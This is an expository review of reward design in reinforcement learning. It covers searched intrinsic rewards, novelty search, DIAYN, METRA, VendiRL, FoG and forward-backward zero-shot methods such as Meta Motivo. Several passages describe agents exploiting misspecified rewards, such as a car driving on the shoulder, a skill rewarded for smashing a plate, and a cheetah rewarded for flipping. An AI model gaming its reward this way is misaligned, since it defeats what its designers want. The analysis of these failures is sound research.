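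Psychologists would describe the early box-opening as play, and Singh and colleagues call the reward for it intrinsic. By this they mean that the reward is only distantly connected to fitness, and they conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree. Eating contributes to fitness more directly than opening an empty box does, but the search selected rewards for both because they increased fitness.

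### Why limited agents need a reward of their own

The follow-up article has a more extreme case. A bird lives in a 3 by 3 grid made of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. Whenever the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The bird can see a worm only when they are on the same square. It can plan as far ahead as it likes using a learned model of the world, but the model is built on the assumption that the bird's current observation is all it needs to know.

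With a reward for eating alone, the bird ate 1.1 worms on average in 10,000 steps. Its model predicted food where it had found food before, so it got stuck. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward that the search found was

$$r = 0.147\,\phi_F + 0.989\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where $\phi_F$ is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this state. The second term pays it for doing what it hasn't done recently. The bird then searched the corridors systematically and ate 408.7 worms, even though its model was as wrong as before.

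In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that such rewards help because they compensate for an agent's limits. To test this, they let the bird see the worm but varied how many steps ahead it could plan. At intermediate depths, the best separate reward helped a great deal, and in some cases the bird did at least as well as one that planned two steps further with the designer's reward. The worm could be up to eight steps away, so at a depth of eight or more the designer's reward was already optimal and no other reward could improve on it. The separate reward also made no difference at depth zero, where the bird doesn't plan and acts randomly.

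The best reward depends on how the agent is limited. In another world, the bird could not tell two squares in a dark room apart. With the designer's reward, it kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best separate reward penalised places that the bird's model predicted badly, so the bird took the long way round and ate about 6.5 times as many worms. The same reward also more than doubled the number of worms it ate in a second world, where a fan blew it backwards. A reward that fits an agent's weakness may be useful in more than one environment.

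Sorg and colleagues only conjectured that an agent without limits gains nothing from a separate reward. Sorg's (2011) dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, argues for this from the definitions. If a designer could choose from every possible way of acting, the best choice would already get the highest possible score on the designer's own measure, so a different reward could add nothing. This is close to true by definition, and no real agent is without limits. Even the bird in the corridors, which could plan without limit, needed help because its model was poor. But the argument implies that a separate reward should help less as agents learn and plan better. Designers would then have more reason to give the agent their own goal directly, and any mistake in that goal would matter more.

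The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, reached a similar conclusion about people. An agent that fully understood the world would do best by maximising its number of descendants, but an agent without that understanding does better if it also values eating and sex.

A reward that fits an agent's limits can contradict what its designer wants. In Sorg's dissertation, the designer values eating a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04. Worms are easy to get, but to catch a fish the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward is positive for worms and strongly negative for fish, because the agent has too little time to learn fishing and then benefit from it. From 26,000 steps on, the signs are reversed. If someone extended the lifetime of an agent with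 the earlier reward without searching for a new one, the agent would keep avoiding fish, which its designer values 25 times as much as worms.

### Learned rewards and a discovered learning rule

Trying every candidate is expensive. A single lifetime for each of the 3,240 rewards takes 243 million steps, and those rewards contain only four numbers. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, replaced the table with a neural network that reads the agent's history since the start of its life and outputs a reward. They trained the network as follows:

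1. An agent with a random policy receives a task drawn at random.
2. It acts and updates its policy using only the network's reward.
3. The method calculates how a small change to the network would have changed the updated policy, and whether that policy would have collected more of the task's own reward over the agent's lifetime.
4. It changes the network in the direction that increases this total.

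A lifetime can include thousands of policy updates, too many to trace back through. The method therefore traces only a limited number and uses a value function for the rest of the lifetime.

In one test, the agent had to find an invisible goal in a set of rooms. The goal stayed in the same place for all 200 attempts of a lifetime. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and to return there afterwards. Two hand-written novelty rewards kept encouraging exploration even after the goal was found. In another test, two objects swapped values every 250 attempts. A few attempts before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for the behaviour that had been best until then, which made the agent less committed to it and quicker to adapt.

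The learned reward also worked for agents unlike those it was trained with. It could still teach an agent whose actions were reversed, so that left meant right and up meant down, and one that used a different learning algorithm. A competing method, which passes on a trained policy instead of a reward, learned faster in the original setting but did badly when the directions were reversed. Zheng and colleagues explain this difference by saying that a reward describes what to do, while a policy describes how to do it. Their evidence comes from small grid worlds, which they describe as proofs of concept.

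The method discovers a reward function, which it evaluates by the total task reward an agent earns over its lifetime. People wrote both the tasks and the task reward.

DeepMind used search to find a learning rule, published in *Nature* in 2025, that determines how an agent learns but doesn't change its goal. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, describes the rule as a neural network that takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs the action probabilities and predictions that training should move the agent towards. The rule serves the same purpose as the formula DeepSeek's researchers wrote by hand to turn rewards into changes to the model.

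According to the paper's abstract, as quoted in Briefly's *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, the rule beat all existing ones on a standard set of Atari video games. The project page by Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), *disco rl*, reports that the rule's predictions capture upcoming events such as large rewards. But the rewards still come from the games, so a better learning rule doesn't reduce the need for a good reward. The released version of the rule came from training on 103 games that people had designed, and the outer measure was how much reward the agents collected in them.

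### Who chose the fitness function?

In all these experiments, the search chose reward functions by their score on a fitness function that people had supplied. Singh and colleagues counted meals as a stand-in for reproductive success and note that they could have counted births instead. Sorg states that he takes the designer's goals as given. This sets aside problems like one he describes, in which a designer rewards a self-driving car for arriving and punishes it for crashing, then finds it driving on the shoulder because the designer hadn't penalised that. Search can't correct this omission, because if driving on the shoulder raises the fitness score, the search will favour rewards that teach it.

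A second search could look for the fitness function, but someone would still have to choose the measure that search uses to compare candidate fitness functions.

Search makes the person's task easier. A fitness function only has to score a finished lifetime, so it can count meals, and the search can find that rewarding water helps. Eureka, in which a language model writes the candidate rewards, also relies on a human-written fitness function. But mistakes become harder to see. Someone who read the four winning numbers in the first experiment would not guess that drinking added nothing to fitness, and someone who read Sorg's reward for short lives would wrongly conclude that the designer wanted the agent to avoid fish.

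In animals, the regress ends without anyone having decided that offspring should count. Variants that leave more copies become more common, and "fitness" is a name for that fact, so the brain's innate drives can have a source that nobody designed.

The reply doesn't apply to a training run, though, because a programmer has to write the rules for when an agent reproduces, what it needs to reproduce and when it dies. Like $F$, these rules determine which agents are selected, even if the program never computes a fitness score. The programmer also chooses the world. In the boxes experiment, the search found the reward for opening boxes, but Singh and colleagues had deliberately set the chance of a box closing so that running between the boxes would bring more food than waiting at one.

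Gaspard tried to remove human design from the environments by replacing the games with sixteen worlds made from neural networks with random parameters. Someone still had to decide how to generate the worlds and which to keep. It is still unclear whether this approach can produce a competitive learning rule.

Programs that copied themselves from computer to computer with nobody in control would be much closer to natural evolution. Nobody would choose their standard of success, but it would also have no connection to anything people want, because selection would favour whatever got copied most. A developer who wants a robot to clean kitchens would still have to make kitchen cleanliness part of the fitness function.

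## Skills learned by being different: novelty search, DIAYN and METRA

The searches for reward functions all ranked candidates with a fitness function that a person supplied. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tried removing it. Their method, novelty search, scores a candidate by how much its behaviour differs from the behaviour the search has already found, and gives no credit for getting closer to a goal.

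### A maze where the goal misleads

Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot senses nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. The obvious fitness function gives a robot a higher score the closer it finishes to the goal. In the harder of their two mazes, dead ends lead towards the goal, while the correct route passes through places much farther from it. A robot stuck in a dead end therefore scores higher than one partway along the correct route, so evolution favours the stuck robot.

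For novelty search, they kept the evolutionary algorithm and its settings and replaced only the score. They defined a robot's behaviour as the place $x$ where it finished, and its novelty as

$$\text{novelty}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest finishing places among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones that were highly novel at the time, and dist is the squared distance. If $k$ is 3 and the nearest robots finished 1, 2 and 3 units away, the score is about 4.7. If all three finished 10 units away, it is 100. Once many robots have finished in a dead end, finishing there gives a low score, so the search favors robots that finish elsewhere.

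Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on each maze and added a control that gave robots random scores. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Score | Easier maze | Harder maze |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Random | 21 | 4 |

Even in the easier maze, rewarding closeness to the goal took about three times as many attempts as rewarding novelty. In the harder maze, it did no better than assigning random scores.

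Lehman and Stanley explain this with "stepping stones", the intermediate behaviours that a search has to pass through. An objective may not reward these behaviours. To escape a Chinese finger trap, for example, you first have to push your fingers together, which looks like the opposite of progress. The more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to know in advance which intermediate behaviours to reward. Novelty search doesn't require this knowledge because it rewards any new behaviour, including the right intermediate ones.

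The second novelty search experiment used a two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk. The first robots all fell over. A reward for distance favours the robot that falls farthest, but falling farther is not a step towards walking. Novelty search rewards new ways of falling until none are left, after which a robot must stay upright to do something new. Over 50 runs, robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for robots selected for distance. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best one selected for distance walked 6.8 metres.

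Lehman and Stanley argue that walls and physics limit the number of behaviours to try, in response to the possible objection that novelty search works only because it tries everything. They tested this by removing two of the maze's outer walls, which let robots be novel by wandering off in slightly different directions without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in 2.

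People also had to decide what counts as different. Adding detail by recording the robot's position 200 times along the way did no significant harm. But when Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, robots at opposite ends of the maze could count as identical, and only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. Comparing robots by where they finished worked so well partly because the task was to finish in a particular place. If they had measured the direction the robot was facing instead, a robot could have been novel by turning on the spot.

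The goal was still used in a separate check that stopped the search when a robot reached it. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty to find a rough solution and an objective to refine that solution, but they don't claim that novelty is the better score in general.

### A classifier that guesses the skill

Novelty search produces many separate networks. An agent with many skills needs one policy that can produce each of them on request. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, trained such a policy without any task reward. Their method, DIAYN, repeats these steps:

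1. The program draws a skill label $z$ at random, for example a number from 1 to 50, and keeps it for the whole attempt.
2. The policy receives the label together with the current state and chooses an action.
3. A classifier, which is a second neural network, sees the resulting state but not the label. It gives each label a probability, and $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability it gives to the correct one.
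4. The agent receives the reward $r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$, where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that label in the first place.
5. Training adjusts the policy to earn more of this reward and the classifier to guess better.

With 50 equally likely labels, $p(z)$ is 0.02 and $-\log p(z)$ is about 3.91. A classifier that guesses at random gives the correct label a probability of 0.02, so the reward is zero. If it gives the correct label a probability of 1, $\log q$ is 0 and the reward is 3.91. A probability of 0.5 already gives a reward of 3.22.

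At first, all 50 skills look nearly the same. But if the robot happens to lean left slightly more often with label 7, the classifier can learn this, and the policy then gets more reward for leaning left when given label 7. Because the two networks cooperate, training is more stable than in methods where two networks compete.

The term $-\log p(z)$ is the same for every skill, but it affects whether the agent gains by continuing an attempt. Without it, every reward would be zero or negative, so an agent that can end an attempt early, for instance by falling over, would do best to end it at once. With it, the agent earns a positive reward for continuing as long as the classifier does better than chance.

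DIAYN keeps all the labels equally likely throughout training. An earlier method learned how often to draw each label, and it drew the more distinctive skills more often, so the others got little practice and stayed indistinct. When Eysenbach and colleagues let DIAYN learn these probabilities, the effective number of skills fell by a factor of ten.

DIAYN also gives a small bonus for acting randomly. A skill that acts randomly has to keep well away from the others, or it will stray into states the classifier associates with another skill.

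On average, the reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states,

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$$

$H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the skill label before observing the state, and $H(Z \mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Their difference, the mutual information, is how much observing the state reduces uncertainty about the skill.

Earlier researchers used the mutual information between an agent's actions and the resulting states as a reward, and called it empowerment. It measures how much influence the agent has over what happens next. If four moves lead to four different squares, empowerment for one step is $\log 4$, about 1.39. If every move leaves the agent where it is, empowerment is zero. An agent with this reward seeks situations that give it many distinguishable options, but the reward doesn't favour any particular use of them. Eysenbach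 and colleagues point out that DIAYN applies the same idea with whole skills as the actions.

### What the simulated robots learned

DIAYN's best-known results come from three simulated robots. The half-cheetah, a flat robot with one front leg and one back leg, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve.

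Some of the skills scored well on the usual rewards for these robots, although nobody had rewarded running or hopping. Hopper skills that hopped or stood for a whole attempt earned at least 1,000 points, while standard algorithms trained directly on the hopper's usual reward reach 1,000 to 3,000. But none of the ant's skills walked in a straight line, and none earned more than about 1,000 points, the score an ant gets by doing nothing.

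The skills also helped the agent learn tasks later. Eysenbach and colleagues took the skill that scored highest on a task and continued training it with the task's reward, and it learned faster than a policy that started from scratch. They also trained a controller to choose among the finished skills. In one task, the ant had to visit five points in order and received a reward only on reaching each one. A controller that picked a new skill every 100 steps did better than three standard methods without skills.

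The controller improved further when the researchers gave the classifier only the position of the ant's centre of mass, so skills could no longer earn reward by differing in the position of a leg. The change was small, but it meant that a person decided which differences were worth learning.

### Why a small movement is enough

That restriction helped because DIAYN's reward does not depend on how large the differences between skills are. If the half-cheetah holds its front leg at 50 slightly different angles, one for each label, and the classifier can tell them apart, every skill earns the full 3.91 points per step, as much as 50 different ways of crossing the room could earn. The agent gains nothing by leaving its starting place, and small movements are usually easier to learn than running.

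A slight difference is enough to tell two skills apart, which is why Eysenbach and colleagues added the bonus for random actions. The bonus helps but doesn't fix the underlying problem. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, trace the problem to mutual information, which doesn't measure distance and so stays the same when the gaps between all the states are stretched. In their experiments, methods based on mutual information left large parts of the environment unexplored.

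The same feature could cause damage outside a simulator. If a robot smashes a plate, the classifier can recognise the change at every later step, so a skill for smashing it could earn the full reward for the rest of the attempt. DIAYN's reward does not distinguish damage from any other recognisable difference.

### Distance measured in time steps

METRA rewards skills for ending up far apart, where the distance between two states is the smallest number of time steps the agent needs to get from one to the other. This distance is still meaningful when the agent sees only camera images, unlike a comparison of pixels. Two pictures of a robot in different rooms may look alike even though the robot needs hundreds of steps to get between the rooms.

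The method trains a network $\phi$ that places every state on a map with only a few dimensions, such as two. A skill $z$ is now a direction on this map. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives

$$r = \big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)^{\top} z, \qquad \text{subject to } \lVert \phi(s') - \phi(s) \rVert \le 1$$

The reward is how far the agent has moved on the map in direction $z$. Moving straight along $z$ earns the full distance, moving at 60 degrees to it earns half, and moving the opposite way earns a negative reward. The constraint applies to any two states one time step apart, so two places can be 200 units apart on the map only if getting from one to the other takes at least 200 steps. Without this constraint, the network could increase the reward just by enlarging the map.

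When we add up the rewards over an attempt, the intermediate positions cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big)^{\top} z = \big(\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)\big)^{\top} z$$

Under METRA, the total reward for an attempt depends only on its starting and ending states. In an attempt of 200 steps with a direction $z$ of length 1, a robot that runs steadily away from its starting place can earn up to 200. A robot that raises a leg, which takes perhaps five steps, and holds it there can earn at most 5. If it lowers the leg again, it earns nothing. Under DIAYN, both the runner and the robot holding its leg in the air could earn 3.91 at every step.

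The map has too few dimensions to represent everything, so training favours the differences that take longest to cross, which for a walking robot are differences in location. This also sets METRA apart from methods that reward the agent for reaching every possible new state. Those methods struggled even with the ant, because its joints can form almost endless new combinations. The maze without outer walls caused the same problem, because the agent could always find something new to do that wasn't useful.

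Park and colleagues tested METRA in five simulated environments against 11 earlier methods. Only METRA learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid in many directions from camera images alone. In most environments, its skills also covered more ground, or more of the predefined kitchen tasks, than those of the other skill-learning methods. A controller that chose among METRA's skills got the best or nearly the best results on five later tasks.

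The agent can also use the map to reach a goal $g$ shown in a picture, by taking the direction $\phi(g) - \phi(s)$ as its skill. With this rule and no further training, METRA did better on five goal-reaching tasks than LEXA, a leading method designed for such tasks.

The robots' designers helped them by colouring the floor so that a camera image would reveal the robot's location. Park and colleagues also point out a weakness in the map, whose distances are the same in both directions even though journeys often take more steps one way than the other. If a robot can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 50 to climb back, the map can place the two positions at most one unit apart. This could make METRA miss useful skills, although it would also limit the reward for smashing a plate, which takes only a few steps and can't be undone.

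METRA measures the distance between two states by the number of time steps needed to get from one to the other, which is still someone's choice about what matters. Pressing a light switch changes a room in one step and can be undone in another, so it earns very little reward under METRA. A household robot needs many skills of this kind.

### A starting point for an unknown reward

Skills learned without a task reward are supposed to prepare the agent for tasks that nobody has specified yet. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) analyses how good this preparation can be. Its theory covers methods that maximise mutual information, such as DIAYN, but not METRA.

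A policy can be described by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. Suppose a house has three rooms, and a robot spends 20% of its time in the hall, 50% in the kitchen and 30% in the bedroom. Its policy is then the point $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$. If the kitchen gives a reward of 1 and the other rooms give 0, the policy earns 0.5 per step on average. The points for all the policies the robot could follow form a solid shape with flat sides. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one of the best policies lies at a corner of this shape, and every corner is best for some reward.

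The skills that maximise mutual information all lie at corners, so each is the best policy for some reward. But there are far too few to cover every corner. Under a mild condition, the number of distinct skills cannot exceed the number of states, while the number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions, that means at most 10 skills and up to 1,048,576 corners. Adding more labels only duplicates skills the agent already has. In one of the paper's examples, which has three states, the method finds only two distinct skills.

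An agent that just picks its best skill will therefore do less than optimally on many tasks. The skills are useful in another way, because their average is a good place to start learning. Call the agent's starting distribution over states $\rho$. An opponent who knows $\rho$ chooses the worst possible reward $r$, and the agent then adapts to a new distribution $\rho^*$. The starting point should minimise

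$$\max_{r}\ \min_{\rho^*}\Big[\,\underbrace{\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r]}_{\text{regret}} + D_{\text{KL}}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho)\Big]$$

The regret is how much less reward the adapted agent gets than the best possible distribution $\rho^+$ would give. The second term measures how far the agent had to move from its starting point. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the best $\rho$ is the average of the skills' state distributions, weighted by the skill probabilities that maximise mutual information. The agent produces this average by picking a skill at random with those probabilities and following it.

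Pushing skills apart produces a good starting point because maximising mutual information puts the average where its distance to the farthest policy is smallest. The skills are the policies farthest from this average, and they determine its position just as the houses on the edge of a town determine where to build a fire station so that it is as close as possible to the house farthest from it.

The theorem assumes that the agent can adapt directly and exactly in the space of state distributions, without having to collect data or work out how to change its network. Eysenbach and colleagues call this assumption somewhat unrealistic. The theorem also doesn't explain why DIAYN's skills sped up later learning, because those experiments started from the single best skill, not the average.

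I am also not convinced that the worst possible reward is the right test. The owner of a household robot wants clean dishes and clear floors, not whichever task the robot is least prepared for. An agent could prepare better for these chores if it had the information that they were likely. But somebody would have to supply that information, and learning without a task reward was supposed to avoid that work.

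### Who chooses the kind of difference?

Every method so far has its own definition of "different": a different finishing place, a state the classifier can recognise, or a distance in time steps. Lintunen (2025), in *VendiRL*, turns this hidden choice into an explicit setting. The user writes a function $k$ that rates the similarity of two skills, with 1 for identical ones. The program puts the ratings for all $n$ skills into a table $K$ and computes

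$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

where $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, numbers that summarise how much the skills overlap. The result, known as the Vendi Score, is an effective number of different skills. Two identical skills score 1, and two with a similarity of zero score 2. If their similarity is 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25 and the score is about 1.75.

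Lintunen first uses the score as a measurement. With a function that rates how much the skills' paths overlap, eight untrained skills scored 2.6, and eight skills trained to maximise mutual information scored 7.6. He then uses it as a reward and trains agents that move around a small square. The only difference between three of the runs was the similarity function:

- When it compared the directions of the skills' average positions from the centre, the skills spread out at different angles.
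- When it compared where the skills spent their time, they pushed away from one another.
- When it compared how widely each skill roamed, some stayed in a small area and others covered a large one.

The third similarity function would count eight skills that head in different directions but roam equally widely as a single skill, so how diverse they are depends on the function used. Lintunen's experiments are a proof of concept in two dimensions, but they show that "diversity" doesn't specify a reward until someone chooses a similarity function.

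### The cheetah that rolls

METRA's choice of time steps as its measure of distance has a visible drawback in the cheetah experiment. The cheetah learns to cover ground in both directions, but often by rolling and flipping, which could damage a real robot. The training still worked, since rolling gets it far from where it started, but the reward doesn't include the owner's preference for running.

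Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, add this preference with a method called FoG. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, such as the language model behind ChatGPT. FoG uses one to obtain a score $f$ for each state and multiplies METRA's reward by it:

$$r = f(s')\,\big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)^{\top} z$$

The score is 1 for a desirable state and $\alpha$ for an undesirable one. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was 0, so movement that ended in an undesirable state received no reward. With $\alpha = 1$, the method is the same as METRA.

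Yang and colleagues obtain $f$ in two ways. If the agent receives numbers such as joint angles, they describe these inputs to ChatGPT or Claude and ask for a short program. For the cheetah, the program checks whether the front of the body has tilted by more than 90 degrees. METRA's cheetah rolled over more than half of the time, and FoG's learned not to. If the agent sees images, they use CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. The score is 1 if the image matches "agent stands normally" better than "agent flips over". With images, METRA's cheetah flipped in over 70% of attempts. FoG's flipped least of all the methods that learned to cover ground, and covered about as much ground as METRA's.

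Both parts of the reward are necessary. When Yang and colleagues trained an agent on CLIP's scores alone, it learned to hold still. The scores were noisy from one step to the next, and a robot can look like it is standing normally without going anywhere. METRA's part of the reward makes the robot travel, and CLIP's score restricts how it moves.

A language description is most useful when a rule is hard to write. Yang and colleagues used FoG to train a humanoid to move around in "twisted" postures. Ten people compared videos of it with videos of METRA's humanoid and chose FoG's as more twisted 90% of the time. For a puppet-like version meant to look as if it were running, they chose FoG's 70% of the time. Their answers did not affect the training. When the rule was easy to write, as with avoiding one side of the floor, a hand-written score did better than FoG.

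Other methods involve people more directly. Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 method that combines mutual information with human feedback, and a 2024 method called DoDont, which trains a classifier on demonstrations of what the robot should and should not do. The classifier's output replaces time steps as the measure of distance. But in the cheetah test, DoDont's classifier had learned to tell good postures from bad ones by the colour of the ground. It gave high scores to flips that were not in its training data, and the cheetah flipped in more than 35% of attempts. The CoinRun agent made the same kind of mistake, but here the mistake was in the reward, so training reinforced the flips.

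FoG can make mistakes of this kind too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the score function isn't guaranteed to be appropriate, and when they reversed some of the scores at random, the cheetah flipped more often. Like an XLand goal, the score depends on one state at a time, so it can't penalise a robot for visiting two places in the wrong order. It also restricts only what somebody thought to mention, so a cheetah that has learned not to flip can still find another way of moving that its owner would dislike.

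## Training for every reward in advance: Meta Motivo

FoG's users had to state their preference before training, because the cheetah learned from it. DIAYN lets users choose the task after training, but it learns a limited set of skills, and even the best of them may suit the task poorly. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed an agent that trains without any task reward and can then calculate a policy for whatever reward function a user gives it.

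Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning. Under the strict definition in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent may not train further or plan ahead once it has the reward function.

### Where a policy spends its time

In the earlier example of a house with three rooms, the time a policy spent in each room determined its reward. An agent that can predict these times can work out its total reward later, once somebody assigns a reward to each room. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) traces this idea to Peter Dayan's successor representation of 1993.

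The prediction is called the successor measure. For an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$, it is

$$M^{\pi}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_{t+1} = s' \mid s, a, \pi)$$

This is the expected number of future steps in state $s'$, discounted in the usual way. To get the value of the action under a reward $r$, the agent multiplies the time in each state by the reward there and adds up the results:

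$$Q^{\pi}_r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s' \mid s,a)\, r(s')$$

One successor measure is enough to evaluate one policy under every reward. Finding the best policy is harder, because the agent would have to compare the successor measures of a huge number of policies.

### Two networks and a task vector

The forward-backward method of Touati and Ollivier avoids this search with two neural networks that turn states into lists of $d$ numbers. The forward network $F$ describes where the agent is heading, and the backward network $B$ describes a state as a place to arrive at. A third list of $d$ numbers, the task vector $z$, selects one policy $\pi_z$ from a whole family. Training aims to satisfy two conditions for every $z$:

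$$M^{\pi_z}(s' \mid s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} B(s')\,\rho(s'), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^{\top} z$$

Here $\rho(s')$ is how often state $s'$ occurs in the training data. When somebody supplies a reward, the agent goes through states from its training data, multiplies each state's $B$ by the reward there, and takes the average:

$$z = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\left[r(s)\,B(s)\right]$$

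Putting the first condition into the formula for $Q$ gives $Q = F(s,a,z)^{\top} z$. The second condition makes the policy pick the action with the highest $Q$. The policy is therefore optimal, because it always takes the best action according to its own value function.

Neither condition includes a reward. The networks learn to satisfy both from observed steps, much as a value function is learned from rewards. After a step from $s$ to $s'$, the predicted time in each state must equal $\gamma$ times the prediction from $s'$, plus one if that state is $s'$ itself. The program draws a random $z$ for each update, which amounts to training for random rewards.

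### Three rooms, worked through

Suppose a robot stands in a hall that leads to a kitchen and a bedroom, and it can't leave either room once it enters. (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach use an environment with this layout in a 2026 paper discussed below.) Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, so staying somewhere forever counts as 10 steps, and let the training data contain each room equally often. With three numbers available, the simplest choice for $B$ gives each room its own position: $(1,0,0)$ for the hall, $(0,1,0)$ for the kitchen and $(0,0,1)$ for the bedroom. $F$ is then the predicted time in each room multiplied by 3, which cancels the $\rho$ of one third.

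After training, the owner offers 6 points for every step in the kitchen, 3 for every step in the bedroom and nothing for the hall. The task vector is

$$z = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\,0\,(1,0,0) + 6\,(0,1,0) + 3\,(0,0,1)\,\big] = (0, 2, 1)$$

The robot compares its actions in the hall:

| Action | Predicted time in hall, kitchen, bedroom | $F$ | $F^{\top} z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen | 0, 10, 0 | (0, 30, 0) | 60 |
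| Go to the bedroom | 0, 0, 10 | (0, 0, 30) | 30 |
| Wait one step | 1, 9, 0 | (3, 27, 0) | 54 |

It goes to the kitchen, and 60 is the total it will collect. In the last row, the robot goes to the kitchen after waiting, because $\pi_z$ does so for this $z$. If the owner had offered 9 points for the hall, 6 for the kitchen and nothing for the bedroom, $z$ would be $(3,2,0)$. The robot would then wait forever, $F$ for waiting would become $(30,0,0)$, and the value of waiting would be 90. $F$ needs $z$ as an input because what the robot does after its first action depends on $z$.

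Now suppose $B$ can hold only two numbers, and training has given the kitchen and the bedroom the same $B$, $(0,1)$. The owner offers 3 points for the kitchen and −3 for the bedroom. The two terms cancel, so $z$ is $(0,0)$ and every action has a value of zero. The robot can't distinguish this reward function from no reward, even though the owner specified it clearly.

### How many rewards fit into a vector?

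Touati and Ollivier acknowledge this loss of information. They prove that perfectly trained networks give an optimal policy for every bounded reward. They also prove that if the networks' average error is at most $\varepsilon$, the policy falls short of the optimum by at most $3\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.1 could therefore reduce the total reward by up to 30 times the largest reward, out of a possible 100 times.

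*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that when rewards may depend on both state and action, a perfect representation needs $d$ to be at least the number of states times the number of actions. This is nine in the paper's three-state world and infinite for a robot with continuous joint angles. With fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted value can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

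The method is also circular, because $F$ predicts what the policy will do and the policy depends on $F$. Nobody has proved that training converges, and in the three-state world it had not converged after 100,000 updates. Zheng and colleagues' simpler version learns where one fixed policy leads and then improves on that policy once. It converged, and it scored higher than the original in eight of ten test domains. But some tasks may require more than one improvement.

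The original experiments went better than the theory alone would suggest. In two mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pacman, agents with large enough $d$ reached chosen positions about as reliably as agents trained specifically to reach goals. After training, they could also take on tasks that goal-trained agents can't, such as avoiding forbidden places on the way. To do this, Touati and Ollivier subtracted a multiple of each forbidden place's $B$ from the goal's $B$. With $d = 25$, the maze agent often stopped right next to its goal, because the short vector blurred the reward.

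For Ms. Pacman, $d$ of around 100 was enough, partly because $B$ received only the character's position on the screen. The agent could therefore handle any reward that depended only on position, but not a reward for eating pellets. Whoever chooses the input to $B$ limits which rewards people can later specify.

Training for "every reward" also involves choosing which rewards matter when $d$ is too small for all of them. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) calculates that the same features are best for three kinds of unknown task: random rewards everywhere, a single random goal, and a few rewards scattered at random. But features that do well on average over random rewards may still merge two situations whose difference matters to a robot's owner.

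### A humanoid that learns from recordings

A humanoid body is a much harder test than a maze. An untrained humanoid that moves at random falls over, so its experience contains little that would help it walk. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) note in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* that forward-backward training tends to collapse to a few poor policies when the data cover too little. Their model, Meta Motivo, controls a simulated humanoid with 23 movable body parts and learns from both recordings of human movement and its own practice.

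The recordings comprise 8,902 motions, about 29 hours in total, from people walking, dancing and doing everyday activities. They contain body positions but no labels or rewards. Training uses them as follows:

1. The program averages $B$ over all the states in a recording to obtain a task vector for that motion.
2. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell pairs of states and task vectors that come from the recordings from pairs that the agent's own policies produce.
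3. The policy learns to make $F^{\top}z$ large and also earns a reward for states that the discriminator takes for human.

Meta Motivo therefore does train on a reward, but not a task reward. Both parts of the objective help. When Tirinzoni and colleagues removed $F^{\top}z$ from the policy's training, the agent did worse at following motions and at maximising new rewards.

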